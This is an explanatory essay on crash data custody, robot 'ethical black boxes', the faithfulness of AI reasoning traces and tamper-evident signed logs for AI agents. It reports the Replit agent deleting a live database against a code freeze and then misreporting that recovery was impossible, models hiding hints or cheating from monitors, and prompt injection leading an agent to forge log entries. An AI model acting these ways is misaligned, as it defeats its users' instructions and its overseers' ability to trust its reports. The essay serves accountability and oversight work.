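Tesla blamed the crash on McGee alone, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road, and said that no car, in 2019 or today, would have prevented it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, done too little to keep them attentive and oversold what the system could do. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about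 $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so it does not settle whether anyone deliberately hid the file. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

### Custody of the data

Cruise had video of the dragging within hours, and Tesla had its file within minutes, so neither dispute arose because a car had recorded too little. In both cases the company under scrutiny also controlled what outsiders could see, so better recorders alone would not have let them see more. For a time, outsiders saw less than the company had.

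A copy on a server is often the safest one, because fire can't reach it and a thief or a careless mechanic can't wipe it. That is a good reason for carmakers to upload data, but not to delete the copy in the car afterwards. UN Regulation 160 requires EDR data to stay in the vehicle until someone lawfully retrieves it or a later event overwrites it. If the same rule had covered video and sensor data, the plaintiffs in Miami would have got the file without a hacker's help. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee, but it does not clearly cover data the car sends to its maker.

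Keeping the data in the car helps much less with robotaxis, because the operator owns the car as well as the server. An open diagnostic port is of little use to an injured pedestrian if the company can tow the car back to its depot that night. Here a regulator would need its own power to secure the data, as air accident investigators have. A simpler measure is anchoring, in which the car automatically sends a regulator the hash of every crash file. The regulator would then know that a file existed and could check that the company later handed over that exact file. The traces on the chip did part of this job in the Tesla case, but only by luck. Anchoring wouldn't have fixed the omissions in Cruise's written reports, but officials could have known from the first day that there was a longer video to ask for.

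### Crash reports in the United States

Since 2021, NHTSA's standing general order has required the companies it names to report crashes that involve an ADS or a driver assistance system like Autopilot. Cruise's incomplete reports were filed under this order. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so it would cover the car that handed over control three seconds before hitting a lorry. NHTSA chose 30 seconds to allow for handovers and for drivers who are confused about whether they are in control.

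The current version of the order dates from April 2025. A company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, but a company does not have to report a crash in which another vehicle bumps into its car and causes $1,000 of damage or less. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but criticised these exemptions and the lack of a serious answer to underreporting.

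In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for another three years. Consumer Reports (2026) supported the extension. In the request, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order in its current form and turned down most proposed changes. It expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports and 3,700 driver assistance reports a year, not counting updates. It will not collect near misses. It also will not collect each fleet's mileage, because it sees the order as an early warning of defects and not as a way to compare companies. Anyone using the reports as evidence for a safety case therefore has to find the mileage elsewhere.

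Some commenters asked NHTSA to have the reports independently verified, and suggestions included cryptographic audit ledgers. NHTSA answered that such design standards were outside the scope of a reporting order, and that verification would add to the burden and delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints, and can open an investigation. Delay is a sound objection to verifying the first report, but a weaker one to requiring an anchored hash, which a car could send within seconds.

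NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the guide to the published files, warns that entries may be incomplete or unverified and that a company's access to crash data can affect what it reports. A maker whose cars upload their data will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so its record may look worse. NHTSA also acknowledges on its crash-reporting page that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies confused the two kinds of automation.

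NHTSA could revisit these choices in a permanent regulation. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*, the agency had intended to propose one in November 2025. In May 2026 it still planned to propose one.

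## Recorders that store a robot's reasons

Recorders in cars store speeds, events and sometimes images, but very little about why the software chose one action over another. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist in Oxford, wanted robots to record that too. *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder to continuously store its sensor data and internal status. Winfield later wrote in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the device should also log key decisions and be required by law. The name reflects the view that deploying a robot without such a box would be irresponsible, though the box itself has no ethical content.

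### The draft open standard

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a standard for robots that deal directly with people, such as care robots and toys. The recorder is a software module that takes data from the robot's controller and sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. One record in the log identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, and another gives the number and dates of the stored entries. The rest hold operational data as plain text. Like a DSSAD, the recorder overwrites its oldest entries when full. The draft sets no minimum capacity.

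| Data | What an entry can hold | Default interval |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The position each motor was told to take and the one it reached | 2 seconds |
| Short-range sensors | Readings from touch, infrared and similar sensors | 2 seconds |
| Camera | A still image | 10 seconds or longer |
| Conversation | The text of a user's command and of the robot's reply | Whenever one occurs |
| Decisions | A four-digit code and, optionally, a reason in words | None given |

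Two seconds between entries is a long gap when recording an accident. In that time, a delivery robot travelling at 6 km/h moves more than three metres. A car's EDR takes readings four times as often.

The draft includes a sample entry from a small wheeled robot, dated 20 April 2022 at 16:40:20. It gives the battery level, the angles of the two wheels and readings from eight infrared sensors. Sensors 6 and 7 read 0.23 and 0.15, and the other six read 0.05. The decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". According to a comment printed beside the entry but not part of it, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. Manufacturers or operators choose their own decision codes, so an investigator would need their list to interpret 0020. Even without it, the investigator could check the stated reason against the higher readings from sensors 6 and 7.

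Every sensor, motor and decision field is optional, so a recorder could comply with the draft without storing a single decision. Each entry ends with a checksum that detects accidental damage but not deliberate tampering. In this early draft (version 0.1), Winfield and colleagues specify a 64-bit checksum but mistakenly leave room for only 32 bits.

### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a research project in Bristol and Oxford, tried out the recorder by staging accidents. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses. Investigators who did not know the script then inspected the scene, interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

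In April 2022 the team staged a pilot accident in which a neighbour found an elderly man on his kitchen floor while a humanoid robot that should have called for help wandered about. Winfield (2022) reports in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that two Oxford researchers correctly worked out the robot's role from the log and from sometimes unreliable witnesses. He withheld their detailed findings because he wanted to run the same accident again. According to RoboTIPS, the team did so that July with specialists in accident investigation and robot safety, who also correctly worked out the robot's role.

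*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier, fictional investigation of the same scenario, which illustrates what such a log can and cannot explain. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, that its own sensors were producing faulty data, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. It contains no entry for the fall. The cleaner provided the likely reason for the faulty data. She wiped the whole robot with disinfectant on her weekly visits because the housing complex told her to.

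Winfield, Webb and colleagues describe a February 2024 trial in more detail in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. The trial involved an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps its wearer lift loads. In the script, a warehouse worker called Paul quarrels with his supervisor Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the suit's strength to push him, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, the suit stops responding, and a box falls on his face. The recorder was designed to store 12 values every second, covering the muscle signals in Paul's upper arms, the resulting commands to the suit, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

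The investigators used the log to determine why Paul was hurt. Every value went to zero when he fell, which they took to mean a complete loss of power, and the organisers had indeed disconnected the suit. But a failed recorder could also have produced the zeros, so the debriefing led to a recommendation for a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is on and working.

The quarrel remained unresolved. The log recorded no movement of the suit's arms at that moment, which counts against a push, but a fault that day had prevented it from recording muscle signals. Even complete data would have covered only the elbows and upper arms, so it could not have ruled out a shove with the shoulder. The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert. They regretted interviewing the witnesses before reading the log, because it would have helped them ask better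 questions.

These trials are encouraging, but the organisers designed both the accidents and the recorders, and they did not report giving the same case to a second team without the log. This makes it hard to tell how much the log improved the result. The exoskeleton trial did not test logged reasons, because its recorder had no field for them.

### IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001, a free standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), treats the logging of reasons as an advanced step. It defines levels of transparency for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. In *IEEE P7001*, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) summarised the draft levels for accident investigators. Each level includes the ones below it.

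| Level | What the robot's makers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

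The standard lets the maker choose the level. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and level 1 for users requires a manual. A robot with a manual and no recorder would therefore comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading.

In one worked example, a fictional company planning a hospital cleaning robot stops at level 3 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That is a sensible choice for such a simple robot. Recorded reasons matter more for systems that learn, but level 4 is also much harder for those systems to reach.

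### Rules and neural networks

In a robot that follows rules, the code that makes a decision can also record the reason. If the rule is to turn left when a sensor on the right reads above 0.1, the robot can log the rule and the reading that triggered it. The entry may still mislead, for example if a programmer changes the rule and forgets to update the text describing it. But an investigator can apply the rule to the logged readings and see whether it produces the logged action.

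A neural network has no such rule to log. It turns an input into an output through very many calculations on values learned from data. Its developers can log those internal values, which produced the output, but people cannot readily interpret them. Developers can also log a readable explanation written by the system. The group that drafted IEEE 7001 argued about this, because such an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce errors of its own.

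Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic reported such an error in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the standard method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so storing internal values would not have given an investigator a reliable answer either.

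Salvini (2025) considers robots that can reason and explain themselves as possible witnesses to an accident. A witness is a better model for a robot's written explanation than a flight recorder is, because investigators listen to witnesses but look for other evidence before believing them.

### Does written reasoning mention the real cause?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They usually test this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the model mentions it.

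*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or the answer itself in metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and R1's in 39%, and both did so less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

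In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgement rates from about 40% to 90%. These rates depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young applied three automated judging methods to the same texts, the overall rates were 70%, 74% and 83%.

Tests without planted hints have found unfaithful reasoning less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" had determined the answers. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 0.04% when it reasoned first. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had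 left most of the hints unmentioned. The two results are compatible, because a test for contradictions cannot detect a hidden influence that leaves the answers consistent.

When the evaluation group METR (2025) made hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, its reasoning almost always revealed that it had used them. Unmentioned causes are therefore most likely to be simple ones that a model can act on without working anything out. This is a problem for accident investigators, because a misread signal or a misleading line in a web page may well be that simple. Newer models also solve more hard problems without any visible reasoning, which leaves more of their decisions without a written account.

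The experiments do suggest a better way to look for causes. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators ask of each suspected cause whether the accident would have happened without it. Investigators can often test this directly on software, whereas with a person they can only imagine the answer. If Starship kept the camera images and the exact software version from the Tallinn crossing, an engineer could blank out the illuminated advertisement and see whether the robot still misread the signal. This test doesn't require a logged reason, though one could suggest which test to try first.

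### The dispute over logging reasoning

The Singapore Consensus calls for logging AI agents' reasoning, including rejected plans. Google's guidance, one of its sources, recommends logging intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder for AI agents that stores the action the model proposed, the checks on it, what ran and what changed, but deliberately leaves out the reasoning. They argue that reasoning traces differ between providers and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual property problems, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging them.

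The point about versions is a good reason not to build automatic checks on the wording of a trace. It matters less after a particular accident, when investigators want the trace from the version that was running. Privacy is a serious concern, since a trace can repeat anything in a user's documents. But the recorder can encrypt the contents of its entries and release them one at a time, and it could do the same with reasoning. The contractual objection is the hardest to overcome. Some providers show customers only a model-written summary of the reasoning, so even a willing operator could log only that summary, and the reasoning it summarizes may itself be unfaithful.

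There is also evidence that reasoning traces are useful despite their gaps. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had one model look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. An investigator would want to know that an agent had written down a plan to bypass a test, or had considered and rejected a safer plan. The absence of such passages is much weaker evidence, so an operator should not be able to clear itself by producing an innocent-looking trace.

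Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalised the model during training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Relying too heavily on traces is therefore dangerous, because companies that expect courts or regulators to read them will be tempted to train for clean-looking ones. Developers should keep that pressure out of training.

On balance, the Consensus has the better default where an operator can get the full reasoning and protect it. Bindschaedler and colleagues are right that the record of actions has to be usable without that reasoning. Their recorder also keeps hashes of the sources an agent consulted and the software it was running, which can help investigators confirm that they are testing the right material. But a hash cannot restore a model that its provider has withdrawn, so an operator that rents a model would need a contract that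 keeps the old version available for tests after an accident.

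## Signed and chained logs for AI agents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit, a browser-based service for writing and hosting software. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such a deletion should never have been possible and promised a post-mortem and an automatic separation of test and live databases.

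Most of what the public knows comes from screenshots in which the agent said it had panicked. The agent had just been wrong about the backup, so its account of its actions is poor evidence. An investigator would want to know which command ran, whether a guardrail had checked it, whether anyone had approved it, and whether the software treated the database as live. Replit held the records that could show this. Nothing suggests that Replit altered them, but if Lemkin had taken the company to court, he would have needed a log that it could not change without detection.

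### Chaining the entries

A simpler example is an agent that decides on refunds for an online shop. A guardrail lets it pay up to €100 and should escalate anything larger to a person. Each log entry holds the time, the order number, the amount, the guardrail's verdict and the version of the rules.

The shop first needs a canonical format, a single permitted way of writing each entry. Otherwise, two programs may write the same data with the fields in a different order, or write 40 as 40.0, and the hashes would differ although nobody had tampered with anything. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) and *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), two proposals for a common log format, use published rules for writing the text format JSON. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a compact binary format for their Agent Flight Recorder because they consider JSON too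 ambiguous about numbers and field order.

The shop then links the entries in a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry in canonical form, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Each hash therefore depends on the new entry and, through the previous hash, on every earlier one.

A reader can follow this by hand with a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the refund in euros, divides the sum by 101 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts from an agreed number, here 3.

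| Entry | Verdict | Amount | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | €40 | 7 × 3 + 40 = 61 | 61 |
| 2 | Allowed | €75 | 7 × 61 + 75 = 502 | 98 |
| 3 | Allowed | €480 | 7 × 98 + 480 = 1,166 | 55 |
| 4 | Refused | €90 | 7 × 55 + 90 = 475 | 71 |

The third refund broke the €100 limit. Suppose an employee later changes €480 to €80. Anyone who checks the log gets 7 × 98 + 80 = 766, which leaves a remainder of 59, but the log has 55, so the check fails at entry 3. If the employee also replaces 55 with 59, the check fails at entry 4, where the calculation gives 99 and the log has 71. If the employee then replaces 71 with 99, every check passes. Only someone who had kept the number 71 could tell that the log had changed.

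The toy function is far too weak for real use, because the employee could have changed €480 to €379 and got the same hash, 55. Most of these systems use SHA-256, and nobody knows how to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

### Keeping the signing key away from the agent

A digital signature on each entry stops anyone without the secret key from rewriting the chain undetected. The employee in the example could do so only if the shop let employees use the key.

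An agent shouldn't have the key either. Coding agents run commands, and a command can usually read any file that the agent's own account can read. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could lead an agent to sign a false entry or send the key to a stranger. After that, a valid signature would show only that someone with access to the agent's machine had made it. Sharif's format still uses the agent's private key to sign entries, though signing is optional. Farley's format is safer in this respect because it typically puts a separate program, called a proxy, between the agent and its tools. The proxy checks each request against the rules and signs a receipt for the verdict. One of Farley's sample receipts records that an agent was refused the use of a tool called "delete_database" because the agent's level of trust was too low. In Lemkin's case, a receipt of this kind, whatever the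 verdict, would have settled whether a guardrail checked the command.

The proxy still copies some details from the agent, and Farley warns that signatures on one such field "do not vouch for its semantic accuracy". A hardware module that signs on request but never releases the key protects the log from the agent and from thieves, but not from the operator.

Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 paper, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, deals with a related danger, that an intruder might take over the machine that keeps the log. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted computer elsewhere. After each entry, it hashes the current key to get the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so they can't forge the earlier entries. They can still forge any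 entry after noon. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for AI agents.

### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

For an outsider to check one entry in a plain hash chain, the operator has to hand over the chain from that entry to the latest hash. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach calculated that proving one event in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes with a classic hash chain, while their tree-based log needed 3 kilobytes.

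The underlying structure is a Merkle tree, built by hashing each entry, then hashing the results together in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Suppose the shop has made eight refund decisions, with hashes A to H. It hashes A and B together to get AB, and likewise gets CD, EF and GH. It combines these the same way to get ABCD and EFGH, then hashes those two together to get the root.

An auditor wants to check that the €480 refund, entry 3, is in the log. The shop supplies the entry and three hashes, which together form an inclusion proof.

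| The shop supplies | The auditor calculates |
|---|---|
| Entry 3 | C, the hash of the entry |
| D | CD, from C and D |
| AB | ABCD, from AB and CD |
| EFGH | The root, from ABCD and EFGH |

The auditor compares the result with the root that the shop gave to an outsider earlier. If the shop had changed the amount to €80, C and every hash calculated from it would be different. The auditor sees no readable details of the other seven refunds. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for one entry in a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

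Crosby and Wallach also showed how to prove that a log has only grown. Someone who saved the root when the log had eight entries can use a similarly short proof to check that a log of twelve entries still begins with the same eight.

The rules that Farley borrows from an existing standard put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry. The Agent Flight Recorder duplicates the last hash when the number of entries doesn't fill the tree. Bitcoin did something similar, and in 2012 its developers had to fix a flaw that let two different lists produce the same root. The recorder numbers its entries, which should make a duplicate obvious, but the rules Farley borrows avoid the problem altogether.

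### What Certificate Transparency has taught

Farley borrows from the standard for Certificate Transparency, by far the largest working system of this kind. Browsers use certificates, issued by certificate authorities, to check that they have reached the real website. In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar created a false certificate for Google, and someone used it to spy on people in Iran. Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google responded with a design, published in 2013, in which authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018.

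The logs have exposed misconduct. In September 2015, Google found a logged certificate for its own domain that it had not requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued it. After further problems, browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

But somebody has to read the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the infrastructure company Cloudflare. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. Similarly, a shop that publishes a root every hour gets little protection if no one compares it with anything.

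Logs can also fail. In 2021, a single wrong bit in a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert meant that nobody could reproduce the root it had signed, and the log stopped accepting certificates. Websites stayed up because browsers already required promises from more than one log. In 2020, attackers reached the signing key of another DigiCert log through a flaw in server management software. An operator of AI agents would likewise be wise to store its roots in at least two places.

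Certificate Transparency makes an unlogged certificate nearly useless, because browsers reject any certificate that no log operator has promised to record. This will be harder to copy for refunds, which reach the customer whether or not the agent logged them. The shop could get the same effect if its payment provider agreed to refuse any refund that came without a signed receipt.

### Agent Flight Recorder

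The Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, combines these parts in a prototype of about 1,500 lines. Each log entry has eight fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite the Replit deletion as one of the incidents the recorder should help explain.

| Field | What it would hold for a database deletion |
|---|---|
| Intent | The command the model proposed |
| Policy evaluation | The guardrails that checked it, their verdicts and the version of the rules |
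| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what the approver saw on screen |
| Execution | The command that ran, with its exact parameters |
| Effects | What changed, or the error |
| Context provenance | The sources the agent had used, and whether the database was a test copy or live |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and tools |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent asked for the action, and with what authority |

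Recording intent and execution separately is useful because a fault between the model and the database could turn a harmless command into a harmful one. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approver sign the specific action, since otherwise the approval field is just text that the operator's software filled in.

They measured the overhead with a program that imitates an agent, running up to 10,000 tool calls on one computer and repeating each test 30 times with different data. The complete recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. These figures are totals, although their summary presents them as overhead. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the recorder added roughly 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. On five real traces from a coding agent, containing 38 actions in total, it added about 14 microseconds. Preparing an anchor took much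 longer, around 30 milliseconds, but the software does that once every 100 entries and could do it in the background. All these delays are trivial compared with the time a language model takes to choose an action.

They also tampered with a log of 10,000 entries in four ways, at ten positions each. The last way was to fork the log, which means keeping two versions of its history with the same beginning and showing them to different people.

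| Attack | Hash chain alone | With Merkle tree | With anchoring too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the final entry because there is no later hash to check it against. The perfect scores confirm that the code works, but they are little evidence of how it would fare against determined attackers, because the test edits left the later hashes unchanged. An operator who wanted to hide something would recalculate them, as the employee did with the refunds. Anchoring catches such recalculation, but only for entries already anchored. The test log filled exactly 100 batches, so its last entry was already anchored. In a running log, up to 99 recent entries would not yet be anchored.

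Structured fields made searching more precise. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log by keyword for one guardrail check, they got 79 matches, only one of which was right. A search of the structured field found only the right one. However, they wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, and they acknowledge that a mature audit system would be a tougher comparison than a plain log.

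The recorder protects the entries it receives, but an action that bypasses it leaves no trace. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and suggests attestation as a partial remedy for later versions.

### Who should hold the anchor

Anchoring is older than blockchains. In 1995, Surety began printing a hash each week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*. To change its past records undetected, it would have had to replace every library's copies of the paper. A digital anchor needs a holder that skeptics would trust about as much as they trust those copies.

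| Holder | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Signs its own roots and stores them | It can sign a second history |
| A timestamping authority | Signs the root together with the time | It may stamp two conflicting histories without knowing |
| A transparency log | Publishes roots in a Merkle tree that only grows | The parties must agree on the log, and someone must watch it |
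| A public blockchain | Stores roots on many independent computers | The evidence itself stays with the operator |

A timestamping authority is cheap to use and receives only a hash of the log. But a dishonest shop could have two versions of its refund log stamped every day and later produce whichever suited it. Publishing the roots reveals a second version if both roots appear under the shop's name.

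The case for a blockchain is strongest when two companies' agents have dealt with each other and the companies had never agreed on a neutral party. Anyone can read the chain, and the anchor remains if the operator goes bankrupt. Anchoring can also be cheap on a layer-2 network, a lower-cost system built on top of Ethereum. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and, assuming low fees and a price of $2,500 for ether, Ethereum's cryptocurrency, projected that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on layer 2. They projected $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

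Anchoring a log to a blockchain still requires prior agreement, because a checker has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and normally learns this from the operator. The operator also keeps the entries and the proofs. If it refuses to hand them over, the blockchain shows only that a log existed. Many layer-2 networks depend on a single company to order transactions, so an outage there delays anchors. An operator can also delay them on purpose.

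Blockchains also rely on signatures. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low as a US government warning raised doubts about elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts. Someone who could forge those signatures could post new anchors in an operator's name. Old anchors would be safer because thousands of computers have copies of them.

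Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who can agree in advance, and they did not test their recorder against either. For most operators, one of those will be the better choice. The shop could also send its daily root hash to its payment provider, which would cost almost nothing and give the hash to the company most likely to oppose it in a refund dispute.

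### Two drafts, no standard

Sharif's and Farley's proposals are Internet-Drafts, working papers for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF has not endorsed either of these individual submissions. Neither is a standard, so a supplier that advertises "IETF-standard agent logs" based on either is wrong. Sharif's draft of March 2026 lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, but that is only the author's aim. Drafts are valid for six months at most. Sharif's had an expiry date of 29 September 2026, and Farley's, from April 2026, had one of 27 October.

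Sharif specifies a log of a whole session, with 11 mandatory fields, seven types of action, a compulsory hash chain and an optional signature. Farley specifies a receipt for a single decision, which is always signed and which anyone with the public key can check offline. A receipt is easier to give to an outsider, but one receipt doesn't show what came before or after it, so Sharif's log is better for reconstructing how an agent arrived at a deletion.

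Both try to protect privacy by storing hashes in place of sensitive data. In Sharif's format, an entry for a tool call gives the tool's name and a hash of the parameters. After the Replit deletion, investigators could have used that hash to check a saved copy of the command, but they could not have recovered the command from the hash alone. Short, predictable data are easier to recover because someone can hash every possible value and look for a match. There are only 100,000 possible refunds between €0.01 and €1,000, so someone who knew the other parameters could test them all in well under a second. Farley's optional commitment mode prevents this by mixing at least 16 random bytes into each field before hashing it.

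The drafts are also unpolished. In one passage of Farley's, programmers are to sign the canonical text, but a later passage appears to require a signature over the text's hash. Two programs written from different passages would reject each other's receipts.

### Signatures that must last for years

Lawsuits can take years, as the Florida case against Tesla did, and a log's signature gets weaker in that time as methods of attack improve. This problem became urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed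 to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They are moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

The statement names no algorithm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed whether the flaws break anything completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. So the statement doesn't show whether anyone can forge an agent's log or whether today's signatures are safe for a decade.

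There are hints about which signatures to worry about. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive US systems to look for several kinds of algorithm. The list, quoted in *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026), includes EdDSA and most elliptic curves used for signatures. That covers Ed25519, the form of EdDSA that Farley's draft requires, and P-256, the curve in Sharif's. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that both are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Garrett is more cautious because the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each type, so leaving Ed25519 out need not mean that it is insecure. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027, without giving a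 specific reason. No official source has confirmed Valsorda's inference, but an operator choosing a signature for a new log has little reason to risk using Ed25519 or P-256.

Hash chains and Merkle trees are safer than signatures because they depend on hash functions, and the NSA's examples are all methods for signatures, certificates or exchanging keys. If Ed25519 were broken tomorrow, a forger could produce a new log with valid signatures and a 2025 date, but could not make its root match one that a payment provider had stored in 2025. A timestamping authority's stamp gives less protection because it is itself a signature and may use the same kind of algorithm.

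Operators can keep old signatures usable as evidence by re-timestamping them. Suppose the shop signed its refund log with Ed25519 in March 2026. In January 2027 it hashes the whole archive, including the signatures, into one root and has a timestamping authority sign the root and the date with a post-quantum algorithm. In 2030 someone publishes a way to forge Ed25519 signatures, and in 2031 a customer alleges that the shop made up its log after the fact. The timestamp proves that the log and its signatures already existed in January 2027. The shop would have to repeat the process before the new algorithm became vulnerable too. If the hash function weakened, the shop would need to rehash the original entries with a stronger one, so it would have to keep those entries.

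Re-timestamping has to happen before the break, since a stamp applied later could just as easily have been put on a forgery. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI withhold exactly when they made their discoveries, so if the flaws do affect signatures, nobody outside the companies can name the last day on which a signature was beyond doubt. Very few people could have exploited the flaws so far, which is a good reason to re-stamp valuable archives now.

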